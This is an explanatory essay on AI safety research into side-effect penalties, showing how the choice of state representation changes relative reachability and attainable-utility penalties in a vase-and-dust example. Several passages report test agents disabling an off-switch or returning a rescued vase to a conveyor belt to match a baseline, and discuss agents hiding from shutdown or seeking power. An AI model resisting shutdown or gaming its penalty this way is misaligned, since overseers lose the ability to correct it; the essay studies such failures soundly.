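# How the choice of state representation decides what counts as an option

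## States, state representations and options

Several proposals in AI safety research would have an AI system preserve or increase options, either its own or those of the people around it. An option here is a state of affairs that an agent can bring about. To make this computable, a designer has to count something, and designers have counted different things: the states of the world that an agent can reach, the rewards it could still collect, the outcomes it can tell apart, and the goals it could attain. Every such count depends on the state representation, which is the rule that determines which situations count as the same state. For example, if a robot knocks a vase off a table, it removes one option in a model that has a single state called "vase intact", thousands in a model that has a separate state for each spot on the table where an intact vase could stand, and none in a model that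 has no variable for the vase.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error, "option" is a technical term with a different meaning. It refers to a course of action several steps long, such as unlocking a door, that the agent can select as if it were a single move. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) build reusable skills out of such options in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. Measures of what an agent could bring about count outcomes and do not need this notion.

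### States, actions and rewards

Most of these measures use the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 2018 textbook, describes it as a loop between an agent, the learner and decision maker, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, a single number, and is in a new state. A transition function, written p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, which can mean passing up reward now.

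One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The model has two states, battery high and battery low. Searching for cans on a high battery either leaves the charge high or brings it down to low, each with a fixed probability. Searching on a low battery risks running it flat, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and it receives a reward of −3. A real office also has desks and people in it, and a real battery's charge varies continuously, but the designer kept only the distinction between high and low charge. That is enough for learning when to recharge, but not for counting options, because a robot that overturned every desk in the building could still reach both states and so would count as having lost no options.

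The formalism allows such a choice. States may be raw sensor readings or symbolic descriptions of the objects in a room, and Sutton and Barto call the choice of representation "more art than science". They impose one condition, the Markov property, which requires the state to contain everything about the past that affects the future.

### From microstates to features

Several layers of description separate the physical world from the short list of states in such a model, and each layer is a function of the one before. The first is the microstate, a complete physical description of the world at one moment, down to the configuration of its quarks. The microstate determines what the agent observes, such as the pixels of a camera image. The state representation then groups observations into classes, called macrostates, and treats all observations in a class as the same state. The last layer groups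 the macrostates again, this time by the values of separate variables, or features, so that a description reads "vase intact, lamp on" instead of "state 4,071". Side-effect measures normally work on the macrostates.

No later layer can recover information that an earlier layer drops. For example, if a colourless poisonous gas leaves the camera image unchanged, the room with the gas and the room without it end up in the same macrostate, however finely the representation sorts the images.

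Merging macrostates into fewer is coarse-graining, and splitting them into more is refinement. Vereecken and colleagues, who adapt an older definition, make the comparison exact. Representation φ₁ is finer than φ₂ if any two situations that φ₁ puts together, φ₂ puts together as well:

φ₁(s) = φ₁(s′) implies φ₂(s) = φ₂(s′).

Only the grouping of situations into states matters, not the names of the states. The finest representation gives every situation its own state. The coarsest has a single state that covers every situation, so no action changes the state. In many pairs of representations, neither is finer than the other. For example, a representation that records each object's colour but not its position is neither finer nor coarser than one that records position but not colour.

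In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) treats what to throw away as the central question in the theory of state abstraction. In one of Abel's examples, an agent has to reach the far end of a wide hallway. A grid N squares wide and M squares long has N × M positions, but the sideways position makes no difference to reaching the exit, so one can merge all the squares in each row and keep only M states. The smaller model is enough for this task, but it may well lack information that an option measure needs. If a shelf along the left wall holds something that a person will want tomorrow, then getting to the left-hand side is an option, but an agent that blocked the way there would change nothing in the model with M states. Abel asks that an abstraction preserve near-optimal behaviour on the problem the agent faces. An abstraction can do this and still leave out what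 an option measure needs, because the measure is supposed to protect what lies outside that problem.

Designers can also choose features that are too fine. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a warning about this by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. Their example is an agent that forecasts demand for an online seller. Modelling each potential customer separately would only expose the agent to irrelevant detail, and broader aggregates would be enough. They add that an advanced system might benefit from changing its own features to predict better, and its designers would then no longer control how fine the representation is.

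Merging states can also make prediction harder. Vereecken and colleagues describe a model in which two states, 2a and 2b, lead to different places under the same action. Once a designer merges them, the result of that action depends on how the agent reached the merged state. The probability of arriving in state 3 is 1 if the agent came by one route and 0 if it came by the other, so the merged model loses the Markov property. To get a usable model, the designer has to choose weights for the situations in each merged class and average over them, and different weights give different models.

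### Why measure options at all

Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, explained the motive in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. She defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that the agent does not need for its objective. For example, a robot causes a side effect if it walks through a vase while crossing a room, since it could have gone around.

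A designer who adds "do not break the vase" to the robot's reward function would have to keep adding such rules, as Lindner and colleagues explain. The designer can fairly easily say what completing the task involves, but to say how the robot should treat everything else, they would have to anticipate whatever could go wrong outside the task. Penalising lost options is a way to avoid listing all those problems. Breaking the vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so the penalty covers the vase without mentioning it, at least if the representation contains vases. Krakovna described research of this kind to AXRP as "minimalistic value alignment", because human values are complicated and hard to specify, and a general heuristic such as low impact may be easier to capture.

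In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) derive the concern for options from the fact that people will probably want other things done later in the same environment, and nobody yet knows which. A robot that has broken the vase cannot put flowers in it next week. Krakovna said in the interview that if nobody had any further use for the room, it would not matter whether the vase was intact.

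Other proposals start from people's options rather than the machine's. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design an objective under which an AI system empowers people to pursue a wide variety of possible goals and penalizes inequality between people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) argues for working with possible goals because people's actual goals change, an observer cannot reliably identify them, and predictions of them stay uncertain. People who can still attain many different things can change course, whatever they turn out to want.

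The attraction in both cases is that nobody first has to find out what people value. It is doubtful how far that holds. Krakovna told AXRP that a measure of impact probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. Human preferences have to come in somewhere, and she named the representation as one of the places.

### The general form of a side-effect penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as the task reward minus a constant times the deviation from a baseline:

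r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows the agent's action, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state, d measures how far sₜ₊₁ departs from s′ₜ₊₁, and β is the constant. The baseline is most often the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. It is a reference point for measuring impact and, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, not a standard for judging performance, so if the vase would have fallen anyway, the baseline contains a broken vase.

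The constant β sets how heavily the penalty counts against the task reward. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an omelette, which an agent cannot make without breaking eggs. The large reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for the eggs. By contrast, an agent that walks through the vase gains only a little time, so the penalty should outweigh that gain. The agent does nothing if β is too high and ignores its side effects if β is too low. In the interview, Krakovna suggested starting with a high β and lowering it until the agent begins to act, though she granted that a large step could skip the useful range.

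Researchers have defined d in several ways. Relative reachability averages the loss of reachability across states, and attainable utility compares how much reward the agent could still collect under a set of other reward functions. Empowerment, a related quantity, measures in bits how much an agent's actions can influence what a sensor later registers. Changing β cannot correct a bad choice of d, because it multiplies every penalty by the same factor and so never changes which of two acts has the larger penalty. That ranking depends on d, the baseline, and the states over which d is computed.

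### A room with a vase and some dust

A room holds a vase and some dust. The vase is either intact or broken, and the dust lies in one of 8 patterns. At the start, the vase is intact. A robot can rearrange the dust from any pattern into any other, and it can break the vase but not mend it. Nothing in the room changes unless the robot changes it, so the baseline is the room as it was at the start.

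The robot is about to do one of two things:

- Act A breaks the vase for good. The dust stays loose.
- Act B varnishes the floor and fixes the dust in its present pattern for good. The vase stays intact, and the robot could still break it afterwards.

Three designers describe this room in three ways.

| Representation | What makes two situations different states | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
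| Fine | The condition of the vase or the pattern of the dust | 16 |
| Vase only | The condition of the vase | 2 |
| Dust only | The pattern of the dust | 8 |

The fine representation refines each of the other two. Neither of those refines the other, because "vase only" merges all 8 dust patterns and "dust only" merges the intact vase with the broken one.

None of the three records whether there is varnish on the floor. In the fine representation, "vase intact, pattern 3" therefore covers a room in which the robot can still move the dust and a room in which it cannot, which is the loss of the Markov property that Vereecken and colleagues describe. The example gets around this by starting each count from the room as it physically is after the act. The transitions are those of the real room, varnish included, and the representation decides only which of the resulting situations count as different.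 A state counts as open if the robot can bring it about in any number of steps. (A designer could add varnish as a further variable, but that would be a fourth representation, with twice as many states as the fine one.)

Most people would say that act A does the damage, because it destroys a vase and nobody had plans for the dust. The penalty formula includes this information only to the extent that the state representation or the measure d supplies it. The question for each measure is which of the two acts removes more options.

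## Relative reachability counts states

If the representation includes both the vase and the dust, relative reachability counts varnishing the floor as a greater loss than breaking the vase, though most people would rank the two acts differently. This result follows from the formula, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018 to distinguish large irreversible changes from small ones.

### Reachability and its discount

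The measure starts from how easily an agent can get from one state, x, to another, y:

R(x; y) = max_π E[γᵣ^N]

Here π is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y when it follows π. E is the average over chance, and the maximum is over policies. The discount γᵣ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. If γᵣ is 0.99 and the agent needs exactly ten steps, the reachability is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Reachability is 1 for the state the agent is already in and 0 for a state it can never reach.

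With γᵣ = 1, the length of the trip no longer matters, and R is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach y. This undiscounted version penalizes only changes that the agent cannot undo, while the discounted version also penalizes changes that take time to undo.

The simplest penalty based on reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability, is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ). It measures how hard it is to get from the current state sₜ back to the baseline state s′ₜ. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

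Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline state:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

For each state s, the formula takes how reachable s is from the baseline and subtracts how reachable it is from the agent's current state. Taking the maximum of this difference and 0 keeps losses and discards gains, so an agent cannot make up for a broken vase by unlocking a cupboard. The formula then sums the losses over S, the set of all states in the representation, and divides by the number of states, |S|, to get the average loss.

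Krakovna and colleagues work through a case with two vases and therefore four states. Breaking one vase rules out the two states in which that vase is intact, so the undiscounted penalty is 2/4. Breaking the other as well raises it to 3/4. By the same arithmetic, breaking k of 100 vases gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The penalty is higher for a hundred broken vases than for one, but the first vase adds more to it than the other 99 together. If the designer records only how many vases are broken, there are 101 states, and each broken vase adds 1/101 to the penalty.

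### One vote per state

The factor 1/|S| weights every state equally. If a designer splits one state into eight, the situations it covered count eight times instead of once.

In the fine representation of the room, the robot can reach all 16 states at the start. After it breaks the vase (act A), it can reach only the 8 states with a broken vase, a loss of 8 states. After it varnishes the floor (act B), it can reach only two states, vase intact and vase broken, both with the dust as it lies now, a loss of 14. The remaining rows are for the other two representations.

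| Representation | Act A: break the vase | Act B: varnish the floor | Greater loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 8/16 = 0.5 | 14/16 = 0.875 | Varnish |
| Vase only | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0/2 = 0 | Vase |
| Dust only | 0/8 = 0 | 7/8 = 0.875 | Varnish |

The robot does the same two things in every row. Varnishing also gets the larger penalty under the fine representation, though a designer might expect that representation to be the safest because it includes both the vase and the dust.

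With n dust patterns instead of 8, the fine representation has 2n states. The penalty for breaking the vase is n/2n, which is always 0.5, because each pattern occurs once with the vase intact and once with it broken. The penalty for varnishing is (2n − 2)/2n, or 1 − 1/n. The two penalties are equal at n = 2, and the penalty for varnishing is larger from n = 3 onwards. At n = 1,000, it is 0.999.

More detail about the intact vase can restore the intuitive order. Suppose the designer distinguishes k spots where the intact vase could stand, and the robot can move it between them. The penalty for breaking the vase is then k/(k + 1), while the penalty for varnishing is still 0.875, so breaking the vase is penalized more once k reaches 8. More detail about the shards lowers the penalty for breaking the vase. With one state for the intact vase and nine for different arrangements of the shards, all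 of which the robot can produce, the penalty is only 0.1.

Nothing about the room itself settles how many dust patterns or vase positions there are. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put an extreme case to Krakovna: if reaching a state meant returning every air molecule to its old position, no agent could do it. She agreed that the representation would have to work at a higher level than molecules and capture the variables that matter to people. A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, drew a similar lesson from relative reachability. It had made clear "how value-laden the ontology needs to be" before a statistical measure on states means anything. (An ontology is the set of kinds and distinctions in which an agent models the world.)

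The count can also change while an agent is running. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that an agent's evaluation of low impact may diverge from human intuition as the agent learns more about the world, and found little literature on the problem. In the room, a robot that starts with the vase-only representation and later learns to tell dust patterns apart would go from protecting the vase to protecting the dust.

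### What the gridworld experiments tested

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. They combined three deviation measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility) with three baselines: the starting state, the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing since the start, and the state that would have followed if it had skipped only its last action. The agents used tabular Q-learning, which stores a value estimate for each action in each state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds. For every penalty, they tried eight values of β and kept the best. They scored behaviour on a scale from 0 (undesired) to 1 (desired), which the agent could not see.

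In the Box environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes it into a corner, where it stays permanently, and a slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. With every baseline, relative reachability scored close to 1 and unreachability scored 0. After pushing the box to the right, the agent can push it back but ends up on the other side of it. Neither path therefore allows a return to the exact starting state, so the unreachability penalty is 1 for both. Relative reachability penalizes the corner path more because a box in the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable.

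Two other environments mainly tested the baseline. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a person who will eat it. When the baseline was the starting state, the relative reachability agent took the dish off the belt, because eating it would make some states unreachable. With either of the other baselines, it left the dish alone. In Vase, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. When the baseline was doing nothing from the start, the agent using the discounted version of the measure collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase is broken in the baseline. Comparing instead with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its last action removed that incentive.

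This is early work with small boards and simple agents. It shows that the formula does what its designers intended when someone supplies a suitable state space. It could not show what happens with an unsuitable one, because these environments contain little besides the agent, the object at stake and the walls, with no irrelevant details, such as dust, to outweigh the box when states are counted.

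Even the Box result depends on the representation. Unreachability failed because the state includes the agent's own position. If the state included only the box's position, pushing the box to the right would be reversible. Undiscounted unreachability would then give that push a penalty of 0 and a push into the corner a penalty of 1, and pass the test. Krakovna granted on AXRP that one could call the lost starting state an artifact of the toy environment, but she thought it reflected a real point, that irreversibility comes in degrees.

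The agents also had to learn which states were reachable. They began by treating every state as unreachable from every other and revised this as they observed transitions, so a state that an agent never encountered added nothing to its penalty. This hardly matters on a small board, but in a larger world the count would depend on where the agent happened to explore as well as on how the designer divided up the states.

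### Representative states, weights and distances

The exact measure requires the reachability between every pair of states. A room with 20 binary features has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say computing this is not tractable beyond gridworlds, and they suggest three extensions, each of which moves the choice of representation to a new part of the method.

One approach is to average over a set of representative states instead of all of them. In the fine room, a designer might pick two states, one with the vase intact and one with it broken, both with the dust as it lies now. The penalty is then 0.5 for breaking the vase and 0 for varnishing, as in the vase-only representation. If the designer instead picks the eight states with a broken vase, the penalty is 0 for breaking the vase and 0.875 for varnishing, as in the dust-only representation. Drawing the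 states at random avoids the choice, but on average it gives the same penalties as counting every state, 0.5 for breaking the vase and 0.875 for varnishing.

Another is to replace 1/|S| with a separate weight for each state, perhaps learned from human feedback, since people value the reachability of some states much more than others. Someone who does not care about dust would presumably give all eight patterns the same weight. Let v be the share of the total weight on states with an intact vase. The penalty for breaking the vase is then v, but the penalty for varnishing is 0.875 whatever v is, because seven eighths of the weight is on patterns that the robot can no longer produce. Weights can therefore make the vase the greater loss, if v is above 0.875, but they cannot make the varnish harmless unless they single out the present pattern, which nobody has reason to prefer. Separate weights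 for each state cannot express "any pattern will do", because that is a statement about a set of states.

The paper's appendix describes a third extension for large state spaces, where an agent may be unable to reach a given state exactly but able to reach a similar one. It uses a distance δ between states. In the undiscounted version, the reachability of s is the highest value of e^(−δ) that the agent can maintain in the long run by settling near s. If δ is 0 between identical states and infinite between all others, this reduces to ordinary reachability.

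Suppose that two states of the room are 0.1 apart if they differ only in their dust, and 5 apart if they differ only in the vase. The penalty for varnishing is then 0.875 × (1 − e^(−0.1)), about 0.08, and the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.5 × (1 − e^(−5)), about 0.50. If the designer swaps the two distances, the penalties become about 0.87 for varnishing and 0.05 for breaking the vase. Setting the distance between dust patterns to 0 has the same effect as merging them, which weights cannot achieve. But somebody has to decide that dust patterns are close together and that an intact vase is far from a broken one. Comparing camera images pixel by pixel would not reliably produce those distances, since dust across a whole floor can change more pixels than a crack in a vase.

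### Future tasks

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues derived almost the same measure from people's unknown future tasks. Their agent receives a bonus for still being able to complete a future task drawn from a distribution F. Each task i gives a reward of 1 for reaching its single goal state gᵢ. With this bonus alone, the agent would again take the sushi, because tasks that involve the dish become impossible once it is eaten. The method therefore adds an imaginary reference agent that starts from the baseline state, and a task gives its reward only once both agents have reached the goal.

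In a deterministic environment, the value of a task is then the smaller of two reachabilities, that of the goal from the present state s and that of the goal from the baseline s′. This can be rewritten as

min(R(s; gᵢ), R(s′; gᵢ)) = R(s′; gᵢ) − max(R(s′; gᵢ) − R(s; gᵢ), 0).

The agent cannot influence the first term on the right, because this method runs the baseline from the start of the episode. The second term, averaged over all goals, is relative reachability. The average gives every state the same weight because the paper sets F(i) = 1/|S|.

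In the new derivation, 1/|S| is the probability that someone will next ask for exactly a given state. For the fine room, this amounts to predicting that 14 out of 16 future requests will be for the dust to lie in a different pattern, which is plainly false. A person who wants flowers in the vase does not specify the dust at all. Krakovna and colleagues defend single goal states by arguing that more complex tasks often break down into simple ones. For example, an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can also do a task that needs both. The problem with the dust is different, because each goal state already specifies more than anyone would ask for. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of F to future work, including the possibility of learning it from human feedback.

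They also tried to scale the method up with a neural network that estimates how reachable a given goal is from a given state. Each update used 10 goals sampled from a store of 100 states the agent had encountered. On Soko-coin-2, a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, an agent without such a bonus caused 2 side effects per episode, the exact method caused none, and the network version caused 0.53 on average. With three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory, and the network version reduced the average from 3 to 1.04. The store of 100 states serves as a list of representative states. If the state included the dust, every goal in the store would specify a dust pattern.

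### Later attempts to scale up

Some of the follow-up work moved away from counting states. Lindner and colleagues contrast attainable utility with "just counting states", and researchers applied attainable utility, rather than state counting, to more complex environments. The most complex test Krakovna could name on AXRP in 2021 was SafeLife, which also used attainable utility. She hoped that a network trained on household tasks would learn features such as "the vase is green", which could then be used to define a penalty, but she had not tried it.

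Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, kept the concern with irreversibility but dropped the sum over states. They trained a network on the behaviour of an agent that acts at random. The network assigns each state a number, and training pushes that number to rise over time. The number stays level while the agent's moves are reversible and jumps when something irreversible happens, so the size of the jump can serve as a penalty. In a 7 × 7 world with vases, each broken vase produced a jump of roughly the same height, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases would be about a hundred times the penalty for breaking one. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the number rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall.

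This method adds up irreversible steps, so eight dust patterns would not outweigh a vase simply because there are more of them. It still depends on what the state contains, and Rahaman and colleagues tested this. When they added random noise to the state, the jumps for broken vases remained clearly visible. When they added a clock, the network relied on it, and every step registered as somewhat irreversible, even when nothing broke. The jumps were still mostly visible, but the clock, a variable nobody cares about, had raised the penalty on everything the agent did.

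Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, in *There Is No Turning Back*, also learn irreversibility from the order of events. They train a model to sort events from an agent's experience chronologically, reasoning that two events that always occur in the same order probably have an irreversible step between them. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes this approach for using a fixed time window and a single threshold for all situations. It instead keeps a running estimate of reversibility from the agent's own experience and adds a mechanism for rolling back a bad move. This estimate still depends on the state representation to determine when an agent is back where it was.

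*When to Ask for Help* (2022) gives the judgement to a person instead. When the agent requests an intervention, a human resets the environment and labels which of the recent states were irreversible. Once the agent enters an irreversible state, it stays in irreversible states until the reset, so a binary search can find the first one. The human can ignore the dust without anyone having to specify a representation that omits it, but the method needs a person available to label states.

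More recent work on side-effect penalties mostly treats relative reachability as background. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses a skipped last action as the baseline, but compares estimated values in imagined situations instead of numbers of reachable states. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility but allows arbitrary scoring functions in place of its value estimates. It also adjusts the strength of the penalty during operation to guarantee a limit on the rate of violations. The paper describes relative reachability as penalizing the loss of "desirable states", but the 2018 formula counts every state in the representation, desirable or not.

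## Attainable utility with random rewards

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces the list of states with a list of reward functions. It penalizes an agent for changing how much reward it could collect under these functions, which are unrelated to its task. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, found that the agent still avoids side effects when these functions are random. In the room with the vase, however, random rewards give even more weight to the dust than relative reachability does, although they had seemed to spare designers the decision about which states matter.

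### The penalty step by step

The designer supplies the task reward R and a finite set of auxiliary reward functions, R₁ to R_N. For each auxiliary function, the agent learns a table of values, Qᵢ(s, a). An entry is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent would collect under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and from then on did whatever was best for Rᵢ. One of the available actions, written ∅, is to do nothing. The penalty adds up how far an action moves these values away from where doing nothing would leave them:

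Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Multiplying a reward function by ten multiplies its values by ten without changing what an agent should do, so this sum has no natural unit. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by the total that the agent could attain after doing nothing, Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), and subtract the result from the task reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

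The constant λ corresponds to β in the general formula. The baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Because some effects take time to appear, most of the agents in the tests compared the two branches after several more steps of doing nothing.

Relative reachability ignores gains, but AUP penalizes them as much as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would let a robot hide to avoid being shut down. If someone is about to switch the robot off, doing nothing leaves it with no future reward of any kind, while hiding raises the reward it can attain under almost every reward function.

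Apart from this, relative reachability is a special case of AUP. It uses one auxiliary reward function per state, which gives 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, and it penalizes only decreases in attainable utility.

Turner and colleagues tested both methods on five gridworlds. A planning agent with the AUP penalty behaved well in all five. The relative reachability agent failed two. It disabled its off-switch in one, and in the other it put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, as in Krakovna's Vase environment. They traced the first failure to ignoring gains and the second to the baseline. They expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it counted gains and used AUP's baseline, so the results are not evidence that rewards work better than states.

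### A separate reward for every state

For each trial, the researchers drew random auxiliary functions uniformly from [0,1]^S, so every state in the representation gets its own number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. They used 30 functions by default, but about five were enough to keep the agent from pushing a crate into a corner. They take this as a sign that attainable rewards under different functions tend to rise and fall together. Otherwise, one would expect to draw an enormous number of functions before finding one that happened to discourage side effects.

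When each state's reward is drawn independently, even very similar states have unrelated rewards. An intact vase with dust pattern 3 might be worth 0.9, and the same vase with pattern 4 worth 0.1. If a designer splits one state into eight, it gets eight draws instead of one, and the best of eight is usually higher than a single draw. The list of states therefore determines the distribution of reward functions.

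### The room with random rewards

The numbers for the room are easiest to calculate for a patient agent, one whose discount factor is so close to 1 that the steps on the way to a state hardly matter. Such an agent goes to the best state it can reach and stays there, so its attainable utility per step is the highest reward among the states it can reach. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest of m rewards is m/(m + 1) on average, which is 1/2 for one state, 2/3 for two and 8/9 for eight.

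In the fine representation, 16 states are open at the start, 8 after act A and 2 after act B.

| Representation | Act A: break the vase | Act B: varnish the floor | Greater loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 16/17 − 8/9 ≈ 0.05 | 16/17 − 2/3 ≈ 0.27 | Varnish |
| Vase only | 2/3 − 1/2 ≈ 0.17 | 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 | Vase |
| Dust only | 8/9 − 8/9 = 0 | 8/9 − 1/2 ≈ 0.39 | Varnish |

Neither act makes a new state reachable, so attainable utility does not increase under any reward function, and these losses equal the absolute changes that AUP penalizes. Dividing by Scale does not change the order, because both acts have the same do-nothing value.

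Random rewards give the same rankings as relative reachability, but the gap in the fine representation is wider: varnishing is 5.25 times as bad as breaking the vase, compared with 1.75 times under relative reachability. Each of the 16 states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so breaking the vase lowers attainable utility for half of all random reward functions, and varnishing lowers it for seven eighths. These fractions equal the relative reachability penalties. The gap widens because the losses also differ in size. Once the vase is broken, the robot can still choose from eight states, and the best of them is usually almost as good as the one it lost. After varnishing, it can choose from only two, so its average loss is larger.

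More dust patterns make this worse. With n patterns, the loss from breaking the vase is n/((2n + 1)(n + 1)), or roughly 1/(2n) when n is large, while the loss from varnishing approaches 1/3. At n = 1,000, the losses are 0.0005 and 0.33. Under relative reachability, the loss from breaking the vase is 0.5 however many patterns there are, but with random rewards that loss approaches 0 as n grows.

The vase's owner also has a reward function, say 1 when the vase is intact and 0 when it is broken. Under that function, breaking the vase lowers the reward by 1 and varnishing it doesn't change the reward, in both the fine representation and the vase-only one. Drawing each state's reward independently hardly ever produces a similar function. The chance that all eight states with an intact vase get higher rewards than all eight with a broken one is 1 in 12,870.

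Power defined as average optimal value also depends on the state representation. Turner told AXRP (2021) that in 2019 there was no formal answer to why random rewards should protect anything people want. To find one, he and four co-authors wrote *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which measures an agent's power by the value it can attain on average over a distribution of reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn independently and the agent is patient, that average is again m/(m + 1). The robot's power at the start is then 0.94 in the fine representation and 0.67 in the vase-only one. In the dust-only representation, it loses no power by breaking the vase. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that in many environments most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open. What counts as "most" depends on which states those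 functions assign rewards to.

### The dispute about air molecules

Krakovna objected that, in the real world, a measure of this kind would mostly reflect things nobody cares about, such as heat dissipation, convection currents and the positions of air molecules. Random utility functions would differ mainly in how they value such details, so most of them would in effect reward particular arrangements of air molecules.

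The growing number of dust patterns bears her out for details that the robot can arrange as it likes. Air molecules are different, since no robot can put them where it wants. Suppose, then, that the dust drifts through all its patterns by itself. A patient robot would collect the average reward over all patterns, either with the vase intact or with it broken. Averages of many independent draws lie close to 0.5, so with 1,000 patterns, breaking the vase costs only about 0.005. Varnish would stop the drift and leave the robot with whatever rewards the present pattern happens to have. That changes attainable utility by about 0.25 on average, upwards for some reward functions and downwards for others, and AUP penalizes both. The objection therefore holds whether or not the robot can control the irrelevant details. (An agent that could not perceive them would not have the problem, but it might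 also miss a poisonous gas.)

*World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, a LessWrong post by Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2019), argues that impact is something that happens to agents, not a matter of how the world's state changes. In this view, an event has an impact on someone if it changes their ability to get what they want. One of the post's examples is a $20,000 bonus, which feels like equally big news whether or not the recipient knows what anything is made of. Another is a jumbling of stars that nobody will ever be able to reach, which changes the state of the universe enormously but makes no difference to anyone.

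Both examples rely on people's actual values, and for those the argument is convincing. Random rewards can give a different answer, even in a version of the stars example where the robot shuffles the dust once, just before someone seals it under glass and nothing can ever move it again. With or without the shuffle, the robot can then reach two states, vase intact and vase broken, and its average attainable utility is 2/3. But the shuffle changes which two states these are, and so changes their rewards. For a single random reward function, the shuffle changes attainable utility by 4/15 on average, or about 0.27. Breaking the vase in that room changes it by 1/6 on average, or about 0.17. AUP with a separate reward for each state would therefore treat shuffling the unreachable dust as the larger impact.

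AUP measures the robot's own abilities. On AXRP, Daniel Filan suggested to Turner that a broken vase is bad because of what its owner can no longer do. Turner agreed that part of the reason for using the robot's abilities is that they are easier to specify, since it is hard to say what actions a human has available. He also argued that there is a limit to how much people can lose as long as they can correct the robot and it can still do the right thing. In the room, this fails if the robot locks the owner out. The robot can still reach all 16 states, so the penalty is 0, even though the owner can no longer reach any of them.

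Turner next replied that the rewards need not refer to states. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post in which Turner first proposed AUP, uses all computable utility functions over histories of actions and observations, and takes a weighted sum of the changes in them. On this account, the gridworld version uses states only because its agent observes the state directly.

In the room example, this means choosing what the camera shows instead of which states to list. If the camera shows the vase but not the dust, the losses are the same as with the vase-only representation, and if it points at the floor, they are the same as with the dust-only one. If the image shows both, the result depends on how the random functions assign rewards to images. Drawing a separate reward for every possible image is equivalent to using the fine representation.

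Turner has a milder kind of randomness in mind, in which each pixel has a random weight and the reward is the weighted sum. A simple version for the room would add one random number for the vase's condition to another for the dust pattern. The loss from breaking the vase is then 1/6 however many dust patterns there are, so it no longer drops out of the penalty. The loss from varnishing is still greater, at 8/9 − 1/2, or about 0.39.

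Turner also pointed out that an agent with such rewards loses little if someone paints a wall yellow, because it can look at another part of the room. That is true, but being able to look elsewhere also reduces the robot's loss from a broken vase. If the robot could reach 100 more states outside the room, each with an independent reward, the loss would be 0.0006 for breaking the vase and 0.0012 for varnishing.

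The most important part of Turner's case is that power is useful for nearly any reward function. An agent that dies can no longer pursue any goal, and one that takes over the world can pursue almost all of them. The measure should therefore detect such events even if the auxiliary functions make no sense to humans. The room example supports this. Suppose that, as a third act, the robot ruins its own battery and can only remain in its present state. The loss is 0.44 in the fine representation, 0.17 in the vase-only one and 0.39 in the dust-only one. Each of these is at least as large as the loss from breaking the vase or varnishing the floor in the same representation.

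In the comments under the 2019 post, TurnTrout describes AUP as a way of penalizing "catastrophically disempowering behavior", and a rough representation may be good enough for that. But a vase gives a robot hardly any power over anything else, so this is no reason to expect random rewards to protect the vase, or the many other things that matter to people but aren't useful for most goals.

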